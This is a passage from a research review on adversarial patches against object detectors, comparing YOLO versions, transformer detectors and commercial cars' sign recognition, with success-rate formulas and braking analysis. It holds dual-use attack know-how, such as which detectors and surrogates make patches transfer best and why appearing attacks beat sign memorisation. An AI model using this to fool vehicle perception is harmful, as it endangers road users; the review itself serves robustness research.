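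*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) gives a clearer idea of how much model size matters. The researchers optimised camouflage patterns on YOLOv10b, a mid-sized model, and applied them to the clothes of computer-generated people. They compared each optimised pattern with random ones in the same colours to control for the effect of unusual clothing.

Across models from YOLOv9 to YOLO12, optimisation lowered average precision by a mean of about 0.37. The drop was 0.18 for YOLOv9e, the largest YOLOv9 model, and 0.50 for the much smaller YOLOv9s. These two models of the same version differed about as much as any two models in the test. The smallest YOLO12 model lost only 0.27, so smaller models didn't always lose more. Some of the smallest models already scored much lower with the random patterns, so their scores had less room to fall.

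A newer detector can also remain vulnerable after being trained to resist patches. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) optimised a patch against YOLOv10b, retrained the detector on images containing it, and then optimised a new patch against the retrained model. They repeated this cycle several times.

Average precision for people was 0.59 on clean images and 0.52 with plain grey patches. When each round of training used only the latest patch, optimised patches lowered it by a further 0.10 on average and by up to 0.16. The evaluation gave each person a 50% chance of carrying a patch, so the effect on people who carried one was probably larger. Including all the earlier patches in training helped but didn't fully restore performance. The result shows that the design changes up to YOLOv10 didn't remove the weakness, but it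 can't be used to rank YOLOv10 against older versions because the team hardened only YOLOv10.

Some evidence on YOLO26 comes from video games. *Detecting Aimbot Cheaters in MOGs* (2026) describes patches that a game can display to expose cheating software that aims with an object detector. The patches worked on YOLO12 and YOLO26 without modification, but their effectiveness varied widely with the model and the patch size. This shows that patches can still transfer to the newest YOLO models, but it is weak evidence about printed patches on road signs, because a game controls exactly what appears on the screen.

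### Why pixel noise is a different test

Some comparisons of YOLO versions use noise instead of patches. In *Delving into YOLO Object Detection Models*, Apostolidis and Papakostas (2025) tested models from YOLOv3 to YOLO11 on 5,000 COCO images with added adversarial noise. The noise could change every pixel, up to a limit of between 1% and 10% of the full brightness range. They found the large versions of YOLOX, a model from 2021, the most robust.

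A patch, by contrast, leaves most of the image alone but can completely change the pixels it covers. A detector could learn to ignore faint noise and still fail when a small area contains a strong, misleading pattern. The YOLOX result therefore doesn't show which version would best recognise a sign with a sticker on it.

Combining patches with noise can also make patch robustness hard to judge. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) reports that patches alone lowered YOLOv8's mAP only from 36.69 to 33.41, but patches with added noise lowered it to 15.87. The same combination lowered YOLO11's mAP from 45.66 to 25.54. YOLO11 therefore kept 56% of its clean score and YOLOv8 kept 43%, but this doesn't establish that YOLO11 is more robust to patches, because noise caused most of YOLOv8's loss and the researchers had not optimised the patches for detectors.

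### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A fair test of YOLO versions would train every model on the same images. Otherwise, a newer version might do better only because it was trained on more signs, or on signs more like those in the test. A fair test would also compare models of similar size, given the gap between YOLOv9e and YOLOv9s.

Input resolution matters because detectors usually shrink the camera image before processing it. At 9 m, the 10-inch patch is about 45 pixels wide in a full-size road photograph, but only 14 pixels wide if the detector works at an image width of 640, and 28 at a width of 1,280. A higher resolution preserves more detail in both the patch and the sign, so it could help either the attack or the detector. When Wu, Guo and colleagues optimised SysAdv at 640 and 1,280 pixels for a wide-angle camera on a moving vehicle, YOLOv5 failed in 72% and 76% of frames,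 respectively. Resolution made little difference in that test, but this may not hold for other cameras or longer distances.

The patch should cover the same share of the sign for every detector, and the attacker should spend the same effort optimising it for each. This takes a lot of computing time. Bayer, Becker and colleagues needed about three and a half hours on a powerful graphics card for each patch, which helps explain why many studies make patches for one model and reuse them on the rest.

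Finally, the detectors should have similar accuracy on clean images, or the researchers should count only the signs that each detector finds without a patch. The table shows how far the main comparisons meet these conditions.

| Comparison | Training data | Model size | New patch for each version? | Treatment of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, signs and other objects | COCO for all | One model per version | Yes | Object must be detected while the patch is inactive |
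| Sya'ban and colleagues, signs | Indonesian signs | Largest models of three versions | No, only for YOLOv8x | Nearly equal scores |
| Pavlitska and colleagues, traffic lights | Same four datasets | Several models | Yes | No figures for the comparison |
| Bayer, Münch and colleagues, people | COCO for all | Several sizes | Yes | Drop from each model's clean score |
| *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams*, people | COCO for all | Several sizes | No, only for YOLOv10b | Drop from the score with a random pattern |

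Bayer, Münch and colleagues come closest to answering this question. They used the same patch size, position and optimisation schedule for every detector, and measured the effect of plain grey patches separately. But their patches were digital and hid people from the detectors, not traffic signs, and the detectors' scores on images without patches differed.

Their results also show that equal effort doesn't guarantee equally good attacks. They had to change the loss function to suit the detector's design, minimising the highest objectness score for YOLOv7, the highest class score for YOLOv8 and YOLOv9, and the sum of the highest scores from both heads for YOLOv10. Against YOLO-NAS, another member of the family, patches made on almost any other kind of detector worked better than patches made on YOLO-NAS itself. Testing it only with its own patches (a white-box test) would have made it look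 much more robust than it was. A fair comparison should therefore try every patch on every detector and judge each detector by the patch that harms it most.

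## Are transformer detectors, or detectors trained on more data, harder to fool?

Optimised patches can fool transformer detectors, but test results conflict on whether transformers are harder to fool than convolutional detectors such as YOLO and Faster R-CNN. On road signs, the ranking changes with the patch size and the measure of success. On people, transformers are usually harder to fool, though several of those comparisons did not test both types on equal terms. The effect of training data is even harder to isolate, because detectors trained on different data usually differ in design and training schedule too.

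### How attention could help or hurt

A convolutional network computes each feature from a small neighbourhood of the previous layer, using weights that stay the same for every image. Distant parts of the image can influence each other only after many layers. An attention layer connects all positions at once, and its weights depend on the image. The layer turns the features at each position into three lists of numbers: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The output at position $i$ is

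$$o_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{e^{\,q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}}{\sum_m e^{\,q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt d}}$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and the key. The weight $a_{ij}$ is large when the query at position $i$ matches the key at position $j$, and the weights for each query add up to 1. The features of a stop sign's red rim can therefore draw on the pole below it or the junction behind it. That context might be enough to identify a sign with a sticker over half its lettering.

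An attacker can exploit the same formula. Suppose an image has 400 positions that all match a query equally well, so each has a weight of 0.25%. If a patch raises the exponent for one position by 6, its weight rises to about 50%. If the patch raises the exponent by 10, the weight reaches 98%. A patch that covers a single position can then dominate what every other position receives, although each position also keeps its own earlier features alongside the attention output.

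Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, built patches that exploit DETR's attention mechanism. The patch moves one key towards the cluster of queries, so all the queries attend to the patch and DETR fails to detect the other objects in the image. An attacker might therefore not need to put the patch on the sign.

Attention lets a detector's features draw on a wide area of the image, and researchers have used this to argue both for and against transformer detectors being harder to fool. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, describe earlier work that found two-stage detectors harder to attack than one-stage detectors, partly because their features draw on a smaller area. By that reasoning, attention should make a detector easier to fool. Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *PADetBench*, suggest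 instead that global attention may explain why DDQ, a relative of DETR, resisted physical attacks well. Neither explanation comes from an experiment that changed only how much of the image the features draw on.

The two designs also differ less than they seem to. DETR applies attention to features from an ordinary convolutional network, so a patch can corrupt those features before attention begins. In the later Deformable DETR and DINO, each query reads from a few selected positions instead of being compared with every key in the image. This largely removes the weakness that Lovisotto and colleagues exploited, though a patch might still influence which positions a query reads. Their result for DETR may therefore not hold for its successors.

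Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024) conclude in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* that attention provides no additional protection. They added faint noise to whole images, which lowered DETR's average precision on COCO from 0.420 to as little as 0.070. In their example image, the area that attention highlighted around the object also shrank. But they didn't run the same white-box attack on a convolutional detector, so the experiment shows that DETR is vulnerable to noise, and not whether it is more or less vulnerable than Faster R-CNN.

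### Three detectors on the same road signs

The best comparison on signs comes from Hingun and colleagues, who trained DINO, Faster R-CNN and YOLOF on the same sign images and optimised new patches against each. On REAP-S, the version with 11 sign classes, small patches succeeded on 28.0% of signs against DINO and about 39% against the other two. DINO's advantage was slightly larger with medium patches but disappeared with large ones, which succeeded on 82% to 86% of signs across the three detectors.

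The 100-class version gives a different ranking. Small patches raised DINO's false negative rate from 14.1% to 32.0%, the largest increase of the three detectors. With medium and large patches, YOLOF had the largest increase. Faster R-CNN, a design from 2015, had the smallest increase at every patch size.

The mAP scores from the same experiment reverse the result again. For each detector, the table compares the estimated share of normally detected signs lost with the share of clean mAP lost. Both are calculated here from the published figures, and the sign losses assume that any sign missed without a patch is also missed with one.

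| Patch | Measure | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Signs lost | 12% | 19% | 21% |
| Small | mAP lost | 19% | 21% | 11% |
| Medium | Signs lost | 19% | 30% | 25% |
| Medium | mAP lost | 36% | 33% | 23% |
| Large | Signs lost | 48% | 67% | 57% |
| Large | mAP lost | 75% | 65% | 42% |

DINO is the most robust detector at every patch size when measured by mAP, and its lead grows with larger patches. However, it never loses fewer signs than Faster R-CNN.

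The confidence threshold probably explains part of the disagreement. Hingun and colleagues set one threshold per detector to best balance missed signs against false alarms on ordinary validation images. A patch may push DINO's score for a sign below that threshold without lowering mAP much. Faster R-CNN's threshold seems to have been more lenient, which makes signs harder to hide. Faster R-CNN missed 4.3% of unpatched signs, compared with 14.1% for DINO, although their clean mAP was similar (72.9% and 68.2%).

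The two versions of the benchmark are consistent with this. In each, the detector that missed the fewest unpatched signs (Faster R-CNN with 100 classes, DINO with 11) also lost the smallest share of signs to small patches. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that the ranking depends on the threshold as well as the architecture. Box placement could matter too, because mAP penalises badly fitting boxes more than the false negative rate does.

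The false negative rate matters more for a car that acts only on detections above a fixed score. The mAP is probably more informative about whether DINO's features are more robust to the patch, and the transformer does better on it. Neither measure shows how DINO would perform against an attack designed for transformers. The benchmark's two attacks, RP2 and DPatch, don't target attention, so an attack that does might be more effective.

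### Changing only the feature extractor

Lian and colleagues tested 48 detectors in a driving simulator, where they could repeat the same view with and without an attack. They used 23 existing attack patterns and didn't optimise new ones for each detector, so these are mostly tests of whether attacks transfer to detectors they weren't designed for.

Only three of the patterns were for signs. The one from RP2 lowered recall by 1.3 to 7.4 percentage points, with the largest drop for YOLOv8. Averaging the published results by type gives a drop of 3.9 points for the eight transformer-based models and 4.1 points each for the one-stage and two-stage convolutional models. The other two patterns often had no effect, and some detectors found slightly more signs with them than without.

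The benchmark does not show that all 48 detectors resist sign attacks. It took its RP2 pattern from work on classifiers, and researchers had known since 2017 that such patterns rarely fool detectors. Its recall measure may also have hidden some of the effect. Lian and colleagues describe the "50" in that measure as a confidence threshold, but by convention it refers to how closely a box must overlap the object, and boxes with very low confidence still count. If they followed the convention, a pattern could lower a sign's confidence score well below the threshold a car would use without changing recall.

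Their tests on cars are more informative, because the attacks were stronger and the team included random patterns as a control. Three of the models also allow a nearly controlled comparison of architectures, because all three are versions of RetinaNet, a one-stage detector, with the same short training schedule on COCO. One extracts features with ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and the others use PVT and PVTv2, two small transformers. The table shows average precision for unmarked cars, cars with a random pattern and cars with ACTIVE, an optimised camouflage.

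| Detector | Unmarked | Random pattern | ACTIVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet with ResNet-50 | 0.850 | 0.511 | 0.349 |
| RetinaNet with PVT | 0.828 | 0.719 | 0.355 |
| RetinaNet with PVTv2 | 0.845 | 0.666 | 0.494 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.772 | 0.375 | 0.141 |
| YOLOv8 | 0.929 | 0.791 | 0.761 |
| DETR | 0.636 | 0.114 | 0.048 |
| Deformable DETR | 0.827 | 0.642 | 0.371 |
| DINO | 0.780 | 0.351 | 0.236 |
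| DDQ | 0.809 | 0.550 | 0.457 |

Both transformer feature extractors made RetinaNet much less sensitive to a random pattern. It lost 13% of its average precision with PVT and 21% with PVTv2, compared with 40% with the convolutional ResNet-50. This fits the idea that wider context helps a detector recognise an object whose surface looks unusual. Against the optimised camouflage, though, PVT was no better than ResNet-50, and only PVTv2 kept an advantage.

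The sign results for these three models are also mixed. The RP2 pattern lowered recall by 5.8 points for the convolutional version and by 3.8 for each transformer version. ShapeShifter, a pattern designed for Faster R-CNN, lowered it by 2.2 points with ResNet-50, 4.5 with PVT and 1.0 with PVTv2.

The complete transformer detectors cover nearly the whole range of results on cars. DETR lost 82% of its average precision when the car had a random pattern on it, so almost all its failure with ACTIVE could come from the car's odd appearance. DDQ held up much better, but YOLOv8, which is convolutional, held up better still. Knowing that a detector is a transformer therefore helps little in predicting how it will respond to an altered surface.

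### Results from patches on people

Transformers do better in the tests on people, where researchers have also examined transfer in both directions. In *Patch of Invisibility*, Lapid, Mizrahi and Sipper (2023) drew patches onto photographs of people and measured five detectors' average precision. Their own attack needs no access to a detector's internal parameters. It makes small random changes to an image generator's input numbers, measures the effect on the detector's confidence, and moves towards the changes that lower it.

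The table gives their results as percentages, using the best setting of their attack for each detector. L-DETR is the transformer. The random search tried random changes to the patch's pixels and had so little success that it can serve as a rough control for the effect of covering part of the person.

| Patch | Tiny-YOLOv3 | Tiny-YOLOv4 | YOLOv5s | SSD-L | L-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 93.0 | 94.0 | 72.4 | 95.4 |
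| Random search | 79.6 | 79.6 | 73.6 | 67.4 | 88.7 |
| White-box attack on pixels | 8.4 | 11.3 | 25.6 | 43.7 | 85.9 |
| Their attack, best setting | 23.2 | 16.3 | 28.6 | 37.2 | 57.3 |

L-DETR was the most resistant of the five detectors. The team's attack removed 40% of its average precision, compared with 49% to 82% for the others. L-DETR also lost only 6.7 points to the random search, while the three YOLO models lost 13 to 20, so part of its advantage may come from recognising partly covered people better. But the team chose its models for speed and low memory use, and two of the YOLO models are "tiny" versions, so a larger convolutional detector might have closed much of the gap.

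Testing a transformer detector only with a white-box attack can make it look more robust than it is. An attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it, yet the white-box attack left L-DETR at 85.9%, while the attack without access brought it down to 57.3%. The white-box attack missed this weakness, so L-DETR would have looked almost immune if that had been the only test. Lapid and colleagues had kept the default settings from the original paper, which may have suited other detectors better.

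Patches also transferred better from the transformer, L-DETR, to the YOLO models than in the other direction. The patch made on L-DETR lowered the three YOLO models to between 44% and 46%, while patches made on the YOLO models left L-DETR at 77% to 80%.

*AdvSerial* found the same asymmetry in 2026 with patches for pedestrians. Patches made on YOLO models had success rates of 16% to 62% on deformable DETR, while the patch made on deformable DETR reached 74% to 75% on the YOLO models. The paper attributes this to patches exploiting features specific to one family of detectors. It may also be that a patch has to disrupt more general features to fool a transformer at all, and that those features also matter to YOLO. If the asymmetry holds for signs, an attacker who doesn't know which detector a car uses would do better to make the patch on a transformer.

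In that experiment, Faster R-CNN, an older convolutional detector, resisted patches made on YOLO models better than the transformer Deformable DETR did. The patches' success rates on Faster R-CNN were only 4% to 30%. These figures need some caution, because *AdvSerial* elsewhere reports a 79% success rate for its own patch on Faster R-CNN, with YOLOv2 as the source model. The paper doesn't reconcile the two results.

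The same paper tested its YOLOv2 patch on three small YOLO models. Recall was 64% on YOLOv8 and 67% on YOLOv10, but 92% on YOLO12, which uses attention. The three models need similar amounts of computation, so size can't explain a gap that large. Attention is a plausible cause, though YOLO12 also differs from the other two in other ways. In the Indonesian sign test, the largest YOLO12 model had the biggest drop in recall of five YOLO models, so YOLO12's apparent resistance doesn't hold for every model size and object.

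### Printed patches in street scenes

*A Comparative Analysis of CNN and Vision Transformer Object Detectors* (Wang, Elhenawy and colleagues, 2026) compared YOLO11 with the transformer RT-DETR on APRICOT, a set of about 1,000 photographs of real scenes containing printed patches. APRICOT dates from 2020, so its patches can't have targeted either detector.

RT-DETR, a transformer, kept 1,417 correct detections, compared with 1,052 for the convolutional detector YOLO11. But it also misclassified objects 406 times, compared with 123 for YOLO11. If those two counts cover all the objects that each detector found, RT-DETR mislabelled 22% of them and YOLO11 10%. The team describes this as a trade-off between preserving detections and avoiding misclassification.

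The counts alone don't show that the patches caused this trade-off. RT-DETR may report more boxes, both right and wrong, on any photograph, and the published figures include no results for the same scenes without patches. The difference between missing a sign and misclassifying it still matters, because a detector that misclassifies a speed limit sign would pass a test that counts only missed signs but could give the driver the wrong limit.

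Thomas, Mkpong-Ruffin and colleagues (2026), in *How the Architectural Design of the Detection Model Can Enhance the Effect*, compared DETR with YOLOv8, SSD and Faster R-CNN. They report that YOLOv8 performed substantially worse under attack, and conclude that architectural choices can make a detector more resilient or more fragile. This is compatible with the other tests, in which no architecture was consistently the hardest to fool.

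### Does more training data help?

More training images, like mosaic augmentation, should help a detector recognise signs that are dirty, faded or partly hidden. But ordinary photographs contain almost no patterns optimised to fool a detector, so more data could raise a detector's accuracy without making it much harder to attack.

The results from Lian and colleagues support part of this argument, because the most accurate detectors were not necessarily the most robust. For example, two convolutional detectors, RTMDet and VarifocalNet, had nearly identical average precision on unmarked cars, at 0.875 and 0.874. The ACTIVE camouflage reduced RTMDet's average precision to 0.625 and VarifocalNet's to 0.205.

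All 48 models learned from COCO, so the number of different labelled images can't explain that gap, but the amount of training might. RTMDet went through the images 300 times and VarifocalNet 12 times. YOLOv8, another of the more robust models, went through them 500 times. But DETR had 150 passes and did worst, while DDQ did fairly well with only 12. Longer training may help, but it clearly isn't enough on its own, and the models trained longest also tend to use stronger augmentation. The benchmark's "training dataset" experiment compares the images used to make the attacks, not those used to train the detectors.

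Hingun and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that training data can matter. They added patched signs to the training images and left each architecture unchanged. The table shows attack success rates on REAP-S with and without this adversarial training.

| Detector | Small patch, ordinary training | Small patch, patched images | Large patch, ordinary training | Large patch, patched images |
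|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 39.2% | 5.1% | 82.0% | 53.6% |
| YOLOF | 38.9% | 12.7% | 86.1% | 64.3% |
| DINO | 28.0% | 0.1% | 83.5% | 4.3% |

With small patches, the change in training lowered the success rate by 26 to 34 points, more than twice the 11-point gap between the best and worst architectures. The content of the training images therefore mattered more than the choice among these three architectures. However, the experiment changed the kind of data, so it doesn't show whether adding more ordinary photographs would make detectors harder to fool.

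DINO also gained far more than the other two from training on the patched images, especially against large patches. But the retrained DINO detected signs better with patches than without them. On the 100-class benchmark, it missed 9.4% of bare signs and only 1.8% of signs with a small patch. Hingun and colleagues suspect that it overfitted to some of the patches. Transformers may learn to ignore patches more easily, but DINO may instead have learned to treat a patch as a clue that a sign is present. That would inflate its apparent robustness and might not help against an unfamiliar pattern.

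The largest increases in training data come with vision-language pretraining, in which a detector learns from images paired with text. This lets detectors such as GLIP and Grounding DINO search for an object that a user names. Nguyen and colleagues compared detectors with and without this pretraining in a broad study on COCO. Their tests of whether attacks transfer between models relied mainly on faint noise, with a standard limit of 10 out of 255 brightness levels per pixel, and resistance to such noise is a poor guide to resistance to patches.

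None of these studies trains one detector on different amounts of ordinary data and then attacks each version with its own patch, and none tests printed sign patches on a vision-language detector. One direct test would be to train DINO on a tenth, a half and all of the same sign collection, set the thresholds so that each version misses the same share of signs without patches, and optimise new patches for each version. Repeating the test on Faster R-CNN would show whether the effect of more data depends on the architecture.

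Scale could also help attackers in a way that such a test would not measure. FTE transferred unusually well to detectors trained on the same images as its surrogate. If many carmakers build their detectors from the same large pretrained model, an attacker could use that model as the surrogate. One patch might then work on several carmakers' cars, even if each new detector is more accurate than the one it replaced.

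## Do the attacks work on cars on sale and in complete driving systems?

The rebuilt attacks have mostly failed against complete driving systems. In the main runs of a 2023 simulation, they never made a car run a stop sign, although one attack sometimes did when the car braked more gently. In a 2025 test on four cars on sale, they hid the sign in only 6 of 90 runs. The Irvine group ran both tests and judged success by what the car finally showed or did as it passed the sign, whereas the early papers counted success frame by frame. This difference alone can turn a high success rate into a low one, even if the detector is just as easy to fool.

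### Why missed frames didn't become missed stops

Wang, Luo and colleagues fed the detection rates from their outdoor videos of roadside stop signs into a driving simulator. As a virtual car approached a sign, the software discarded detections at random to match the rate measured in each distance band. For example, YOLO v2 had missed the RP2 sign in 10% of frames at 5 to 10 m, so the software discarded 10% of the virtual car's detections at that distance.

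The remaining detections went through the rest of a driving system. A tracker linked the boxes from successive frames into one object, a planner from the driving system Baidu Apollo set the car's course, and a controller from the driver-assistance system OpenPilot set its speed. The team counted a violation whenever the car crossed the stop line, and none of the attacks caused one in ten runs at each of three speeds (25, 30 and 35 mph).

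Braking distance explains much of this result. A car travelling at speed $v$ with deceleration $a$ needs a distance of

$$d_{\text{brake}}=\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. With hard braking at 6 m/s², this is about 10 m from 25 mph, 15 m from 30 mph and 20 m from 35 mph. An attacker has to keep the car from registering the sign until it is closer than this. Hiding the sign after that point makes no difference, because the car has either started to brake or can no longer stop in time.

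The table shows how often each detector found the attacked sign in the last 5 m before the car had to brake. The rate for a bare sign is in parentheses.

| Speed | Distance band | YOLO v2, RP2 | YOLO v3, SIB | YOLO v3, FTE | YOLO v5, FTE | Faster R-CNN, SIB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 10–15 m | 76% (71%) | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) |
| 30 mph | 15–20 m | 35% (31%) | 90% (100%) | 87% (100%) | 99.7% (100%) | 100% (100%) |
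| 35 mph | 20–25 m | 0.1% (0%) | 38% (80%) | 43% (80%) | 88% (99%) | 100% (100%) |

At 25 and 30 mph, every detector except YOLO v2 found the attacked sign in at least 87% of the frames that mattered. The patches worked mainly at longer distances, when the car still had time to find the sign.

The tracker makes hiding a sign harder still, because it keeps tracking an object through short gaps in detection. With Baidu Apollo's settings, it starts tracking a sign after four detections in a row and drops it only after six misses in a row. YOLO v3 missed the SIB sign in 9.6% of frames at 15 to 20 m. If misses were independent, the chance of missing the sign in six given consecutive frames would be less than one in a million.

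Some of the results with no violations are weak evidence that RP2 fails. YOLO v2 never detects even a sign without a patch beyond 20 m, so a car relying on it could hardly stop from 35 mph whether or not the sign had a patch. The main results list no violations at any speed, but a later table, limited to speeds at which the car always stopped for a sign without a patch, omits YOLO v2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLO v3 at 35 mph. So the evidence that RP2 fails seems to come from the runs at 25 mph.

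The result also depends on how hard the car brakes. Wang, Luo and colleagues repeated the FTE test on YOLO v5 at 35 mph with three tracker settings and two braking rates. There were still no violations with hard braking. With gentler braking at 3.4 m/s², which takes about 36 m to stop the car, it ran the stop sign in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with those of Autoware, another driving system. The average over all six combinations was 18%. Some of those violations might have happened without a patch, because YOLO v5 detected a bare sign in only 25.3% of frames at 35 to 40 m, and the paper gives no bare-sign results for these settings.

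Discarding detections independently from frame to frame may also have made the attacks look weaker than they are. On a real road, misses probably come in runs, because the angle and light barely change from one frame to the next. YOLO v5 missed the FTE sign in 51.6% of frames at 25 to 30 m. If those misses were independent, it would miss the sign in all of any six consecutive frames about 2% of the time. If they came in long runs, the tracker would lose the sign much more often.

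The simulated car did fail in other tests. The same paper tested an existing attack that hides pedestrians with a printed T-shirt pattern, and the car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs on average. The paper gives no collision rate for an ordinary shirt, so the pattern may not have caused all of these collisions. Redesigned versions of RP2 and FTE also made the car run stop signs. In a later simulation with one of the redesigned patches, Wu, Guo and colleagues found that an undefended car's stopping performance worsened rapidly as its speed rose from 20 to 40 km/h.

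Other parts of a driving system can also override the image model's output when a patch causes an error. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked three complete driving programs in the CARLA simulator. They designed their patches to stop the car or steer it out of its lane, not to hide signs. They optimised the patches with full access to each program's image model but not to its other parts.

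Some of the steering patches fooled the model without moving the car off course. Two of the programs compare the planned path with the next GPS target and ignore the model if the two differ too much. Steering attacks needed more tailoring to each program than stopping attacks, which often worked across programs. Checking the camera against a map might similarly limit the effect of a sign-hiding patch, but this study didn't test that.

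### The test on four production cars

Earlier tests on commercial traffic sign recognition each covered a single car model, which the researchers sometimes didn't identify. For example, Jia and colleagues reported that FTE worked on a commercial system, but one success can't show whether other cars are vulnerable. Wang, Xie and colleagues therefore tested four models from leading brands in the United States. They estimate that these represent at least 33.2% of the commercial sign recognition systems sold there in 2023.

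The team made patches for stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs using three attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE. They optimised each attack on two surrogate models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, which gave six patches per type of sign. They couldn't inspect the cars' models, so all the attacks were transfer attacks. The cars passed the signs at 5 mph on sunny afternoons, and the team counted an attack as successful only if the car failed to display the sign.

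The tests covered 30 combinations of sign, attack, surrogate model and car, with three runs each. Two combinations, both on one car's stop-sign function, succeeded in all three runs, and the other 28 never succeeded. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers.

That average combines very different results from different cars. The team tested six patches per sign and 30 combinations in total, which implies five sign functions across the four cars. Two of the six patches (33%) worked on the vulnerable function, and none worked on the other four. The 33% is close to the 39.1% average that the same attacks achieved frame by frame on six academic detectors, even though hiding a sign for a car's whole approach is harder than hiding it in a single frame.

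Wang, Xie and colleagues conclude that some commercial systems can be much more vulnerable than academic models. A low average success rate therefore doesn't show that a given carmaker's system is safe. A patch could still work every time on one particular car, which is enough for an attacker targeting that car.

### Signs that stay in memory

While looking for reasons for the low success rate, the team found that some cars keep signs in memory after they are out of view. The team showed each of four cars a stop sign for one second, then hid it for 60 seconds. Three of the cars still had it in memory.

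Wang, Xie and colleagues call this spatial memorisation. Once the car detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and location until the sign no longer matters, usually because the car has passed it. The trackers in the 2023 simulation dropped objects much sooner, after at most 40 missed frames, or two seconds at 20 frames a second.

Memorisation is useful in ordinary driving because a passing lorry may block the camera's view of a sign. It also makes hiding attacks much harder, because a single detection can undo all the misses before and after it. It makes appearing attacks easier, because the car keeps a false sign in memory after detecting it once.

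The team's presentation illustrates this with a car's approach split into two equal parts. A patch that fails throughout one part and works throughout the other has a frame-level success rate of 50%. Its system-level rate is 0% if it is meant to hide a sign, because the car detects and memorises the sign in the part where the patch fails, and 100% if it is meant to create a false sign.

### Success over a whole approach

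The same idea leads to a general formula. Suppose a car covers a distance $d$ at speed $v$ as it approaches a sign, and has to see the sign for a time $t$ to memorise it. The approach then contains $m=d/(vt)$ segments in which the car could memorise the sign. If the patch succeeds in segment $i$ with probability $f_i$, and the segments are independent, the system-level success rates are

$$P_{\text{hide}}=\prod_{i=1}^{m} f_i,\qquad P_{\text{appear}}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{m}(1-f_i)$$

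A hiding attack has to succeed in every segment, while an appearing attack needs only one. If the patch has the same success rate $x$ in every segment, the formulas become

$$P_{\text{hide}}=x^m,\qquad P_{\text{appear}}=1-(1-x)^m$$

With $x=0.5$ and $m=5$, both attacks would have a frame-level rate of 50%, but the hiding attack succeeds in $0.5^5$, or 3.1%, of approaches and the appearing attack in 96.9%. An appearing patch that works in only 10% of each segment would still succeed in 41% of approaches.

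For the same average rate, hiding is even harder when the rates are uneven, because a low rate in one segment lowers the whole product. This matters for RP2, SIB and FTE, whose effects vary greatly with distance. The table shows the team's white-box results at 0 to 30 m before and after the correction.

| Attack | Detector | Frame-level success | System-level success |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | YOLO v2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
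| SIB | YOLO v3 | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | YOLO v5 | 47.5% | 5.2% |

SIB keeps much more of its success than RP2 because it is not very weak at any range of distances. RP2 rarely worked at 5 to 10 m, which gives a car a good chance of memorising the sign. The team rebuilt SIB for the 2025 paper, and that version hid the sign from YOLO v3 in most frames at every distance, unlike the original SIB images used in the 2023 simulation.

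The correction also affects how much a design change seems to improve an attack. Wang, Xie and colleagues found that some design changes raised frame-level success by more than 20% but system-level success by only 1%. This can happen when a change helps at distances where the patch already works fairly well but makes almost no difference at the distance where it works worst.

System-level rates also largely exclude clean misses, where the detector misses a sign because it is too far away and not because of the attack. These misses inflated RP2's frame-level rate. YOLO v2 found the bare sign in every frame within 10 m, so a bare sign would have a system-level "attack success" rate of zero.

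The exact percentages are less reliable, because they depend on the length of the segments. YOLO v2 missed the RP2 sign in 41.8%, 10.0%, 23.8%, 65.4%, 99.9% and 100% of frames in the six distance bands, from nearest to farthest. Multiplying all six rates gives a system-level rate of 0.7%. Averaging neighbouring bands into three segments of about 10 m, then multiplying, gives 11.5%. The published rate is 6.6%.

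The formula assumes that segments are independent, which probably makes hiding look too difficult. A patch that works at 15 m in a certain light may be more likely than usual to work at 12 m as well. If success at the hardest distance guaranteed success at all the others, the system-level rate would equal the rate in the weakest segment. For RP2, with the six bands above, that would be 10.0%, still far below 56.8%. The assumption therefore matters less for RP2 than for a patch with similar success at every distance. If such a patch hid the sign throughout half of the approaches and never in the others, its system-level rate would be 50%, but the formula with five segments would give 3.1%.

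The formula also ignores braking distance. If a hiding patch works until the car is 5 m away and the car then detects the sign, the attack counts as a system-level failure. This is the right result for a system that only displays signs to the driver, but a car that has to stop may already be too close to stop in time.

### How much the four-car test shows

Three runs are too few to show whether a particular patch works on a particular car. A patch with a true success rate of $p$ fails three times in a row with probability $(1-p)^3$, which is still 5% when $p$ is 63%. At 95% confidence, three failures are therefore compatible with a true success rate as high as 63%, and three successes with a rate as low as 37%.

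The test is more informative about the average. Six successes in 90 independent runs would put the true average below about 13% at the same confidence level. But the runs don't look independent, since every patch either succeeded all three times or failed all three times, so repeating a run may have added little information. If each combination counts only once, two successes in 30 give an upper limit of about 20%. That is still well below 51.6%, so the small number of runs alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

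The comparison with 51.6% is also misleading because the original papers counted frames, whereas the car test counted whole approaches. If each approach had just four independent segments, and the patch had a 51.6% chance of hiding the sign in each, it would hide the sign in all four in about 7% of approaches, almost exactly the measured rate. The change in counting could therefore explain the entire drop, even if the cars' detectors were no more robust than the academic ones. This is unproven, because neither the number of segments nor the frame-level rate on the cars is known.

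Memorisation can't explain every result, though. The car that doesn't memorise signs also resisted the attacks, probably because its detector recognised the patched signs often enough, so the car that failed must be one of the three that memorise signs. A patch with a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each of 13 segments would succeed in only 25% of approaches, and in three approaches in a row less than 2% of the time. The two successful patches must have hidden the sign from that car almost continuously, unless their successes in different segments were closely linked.

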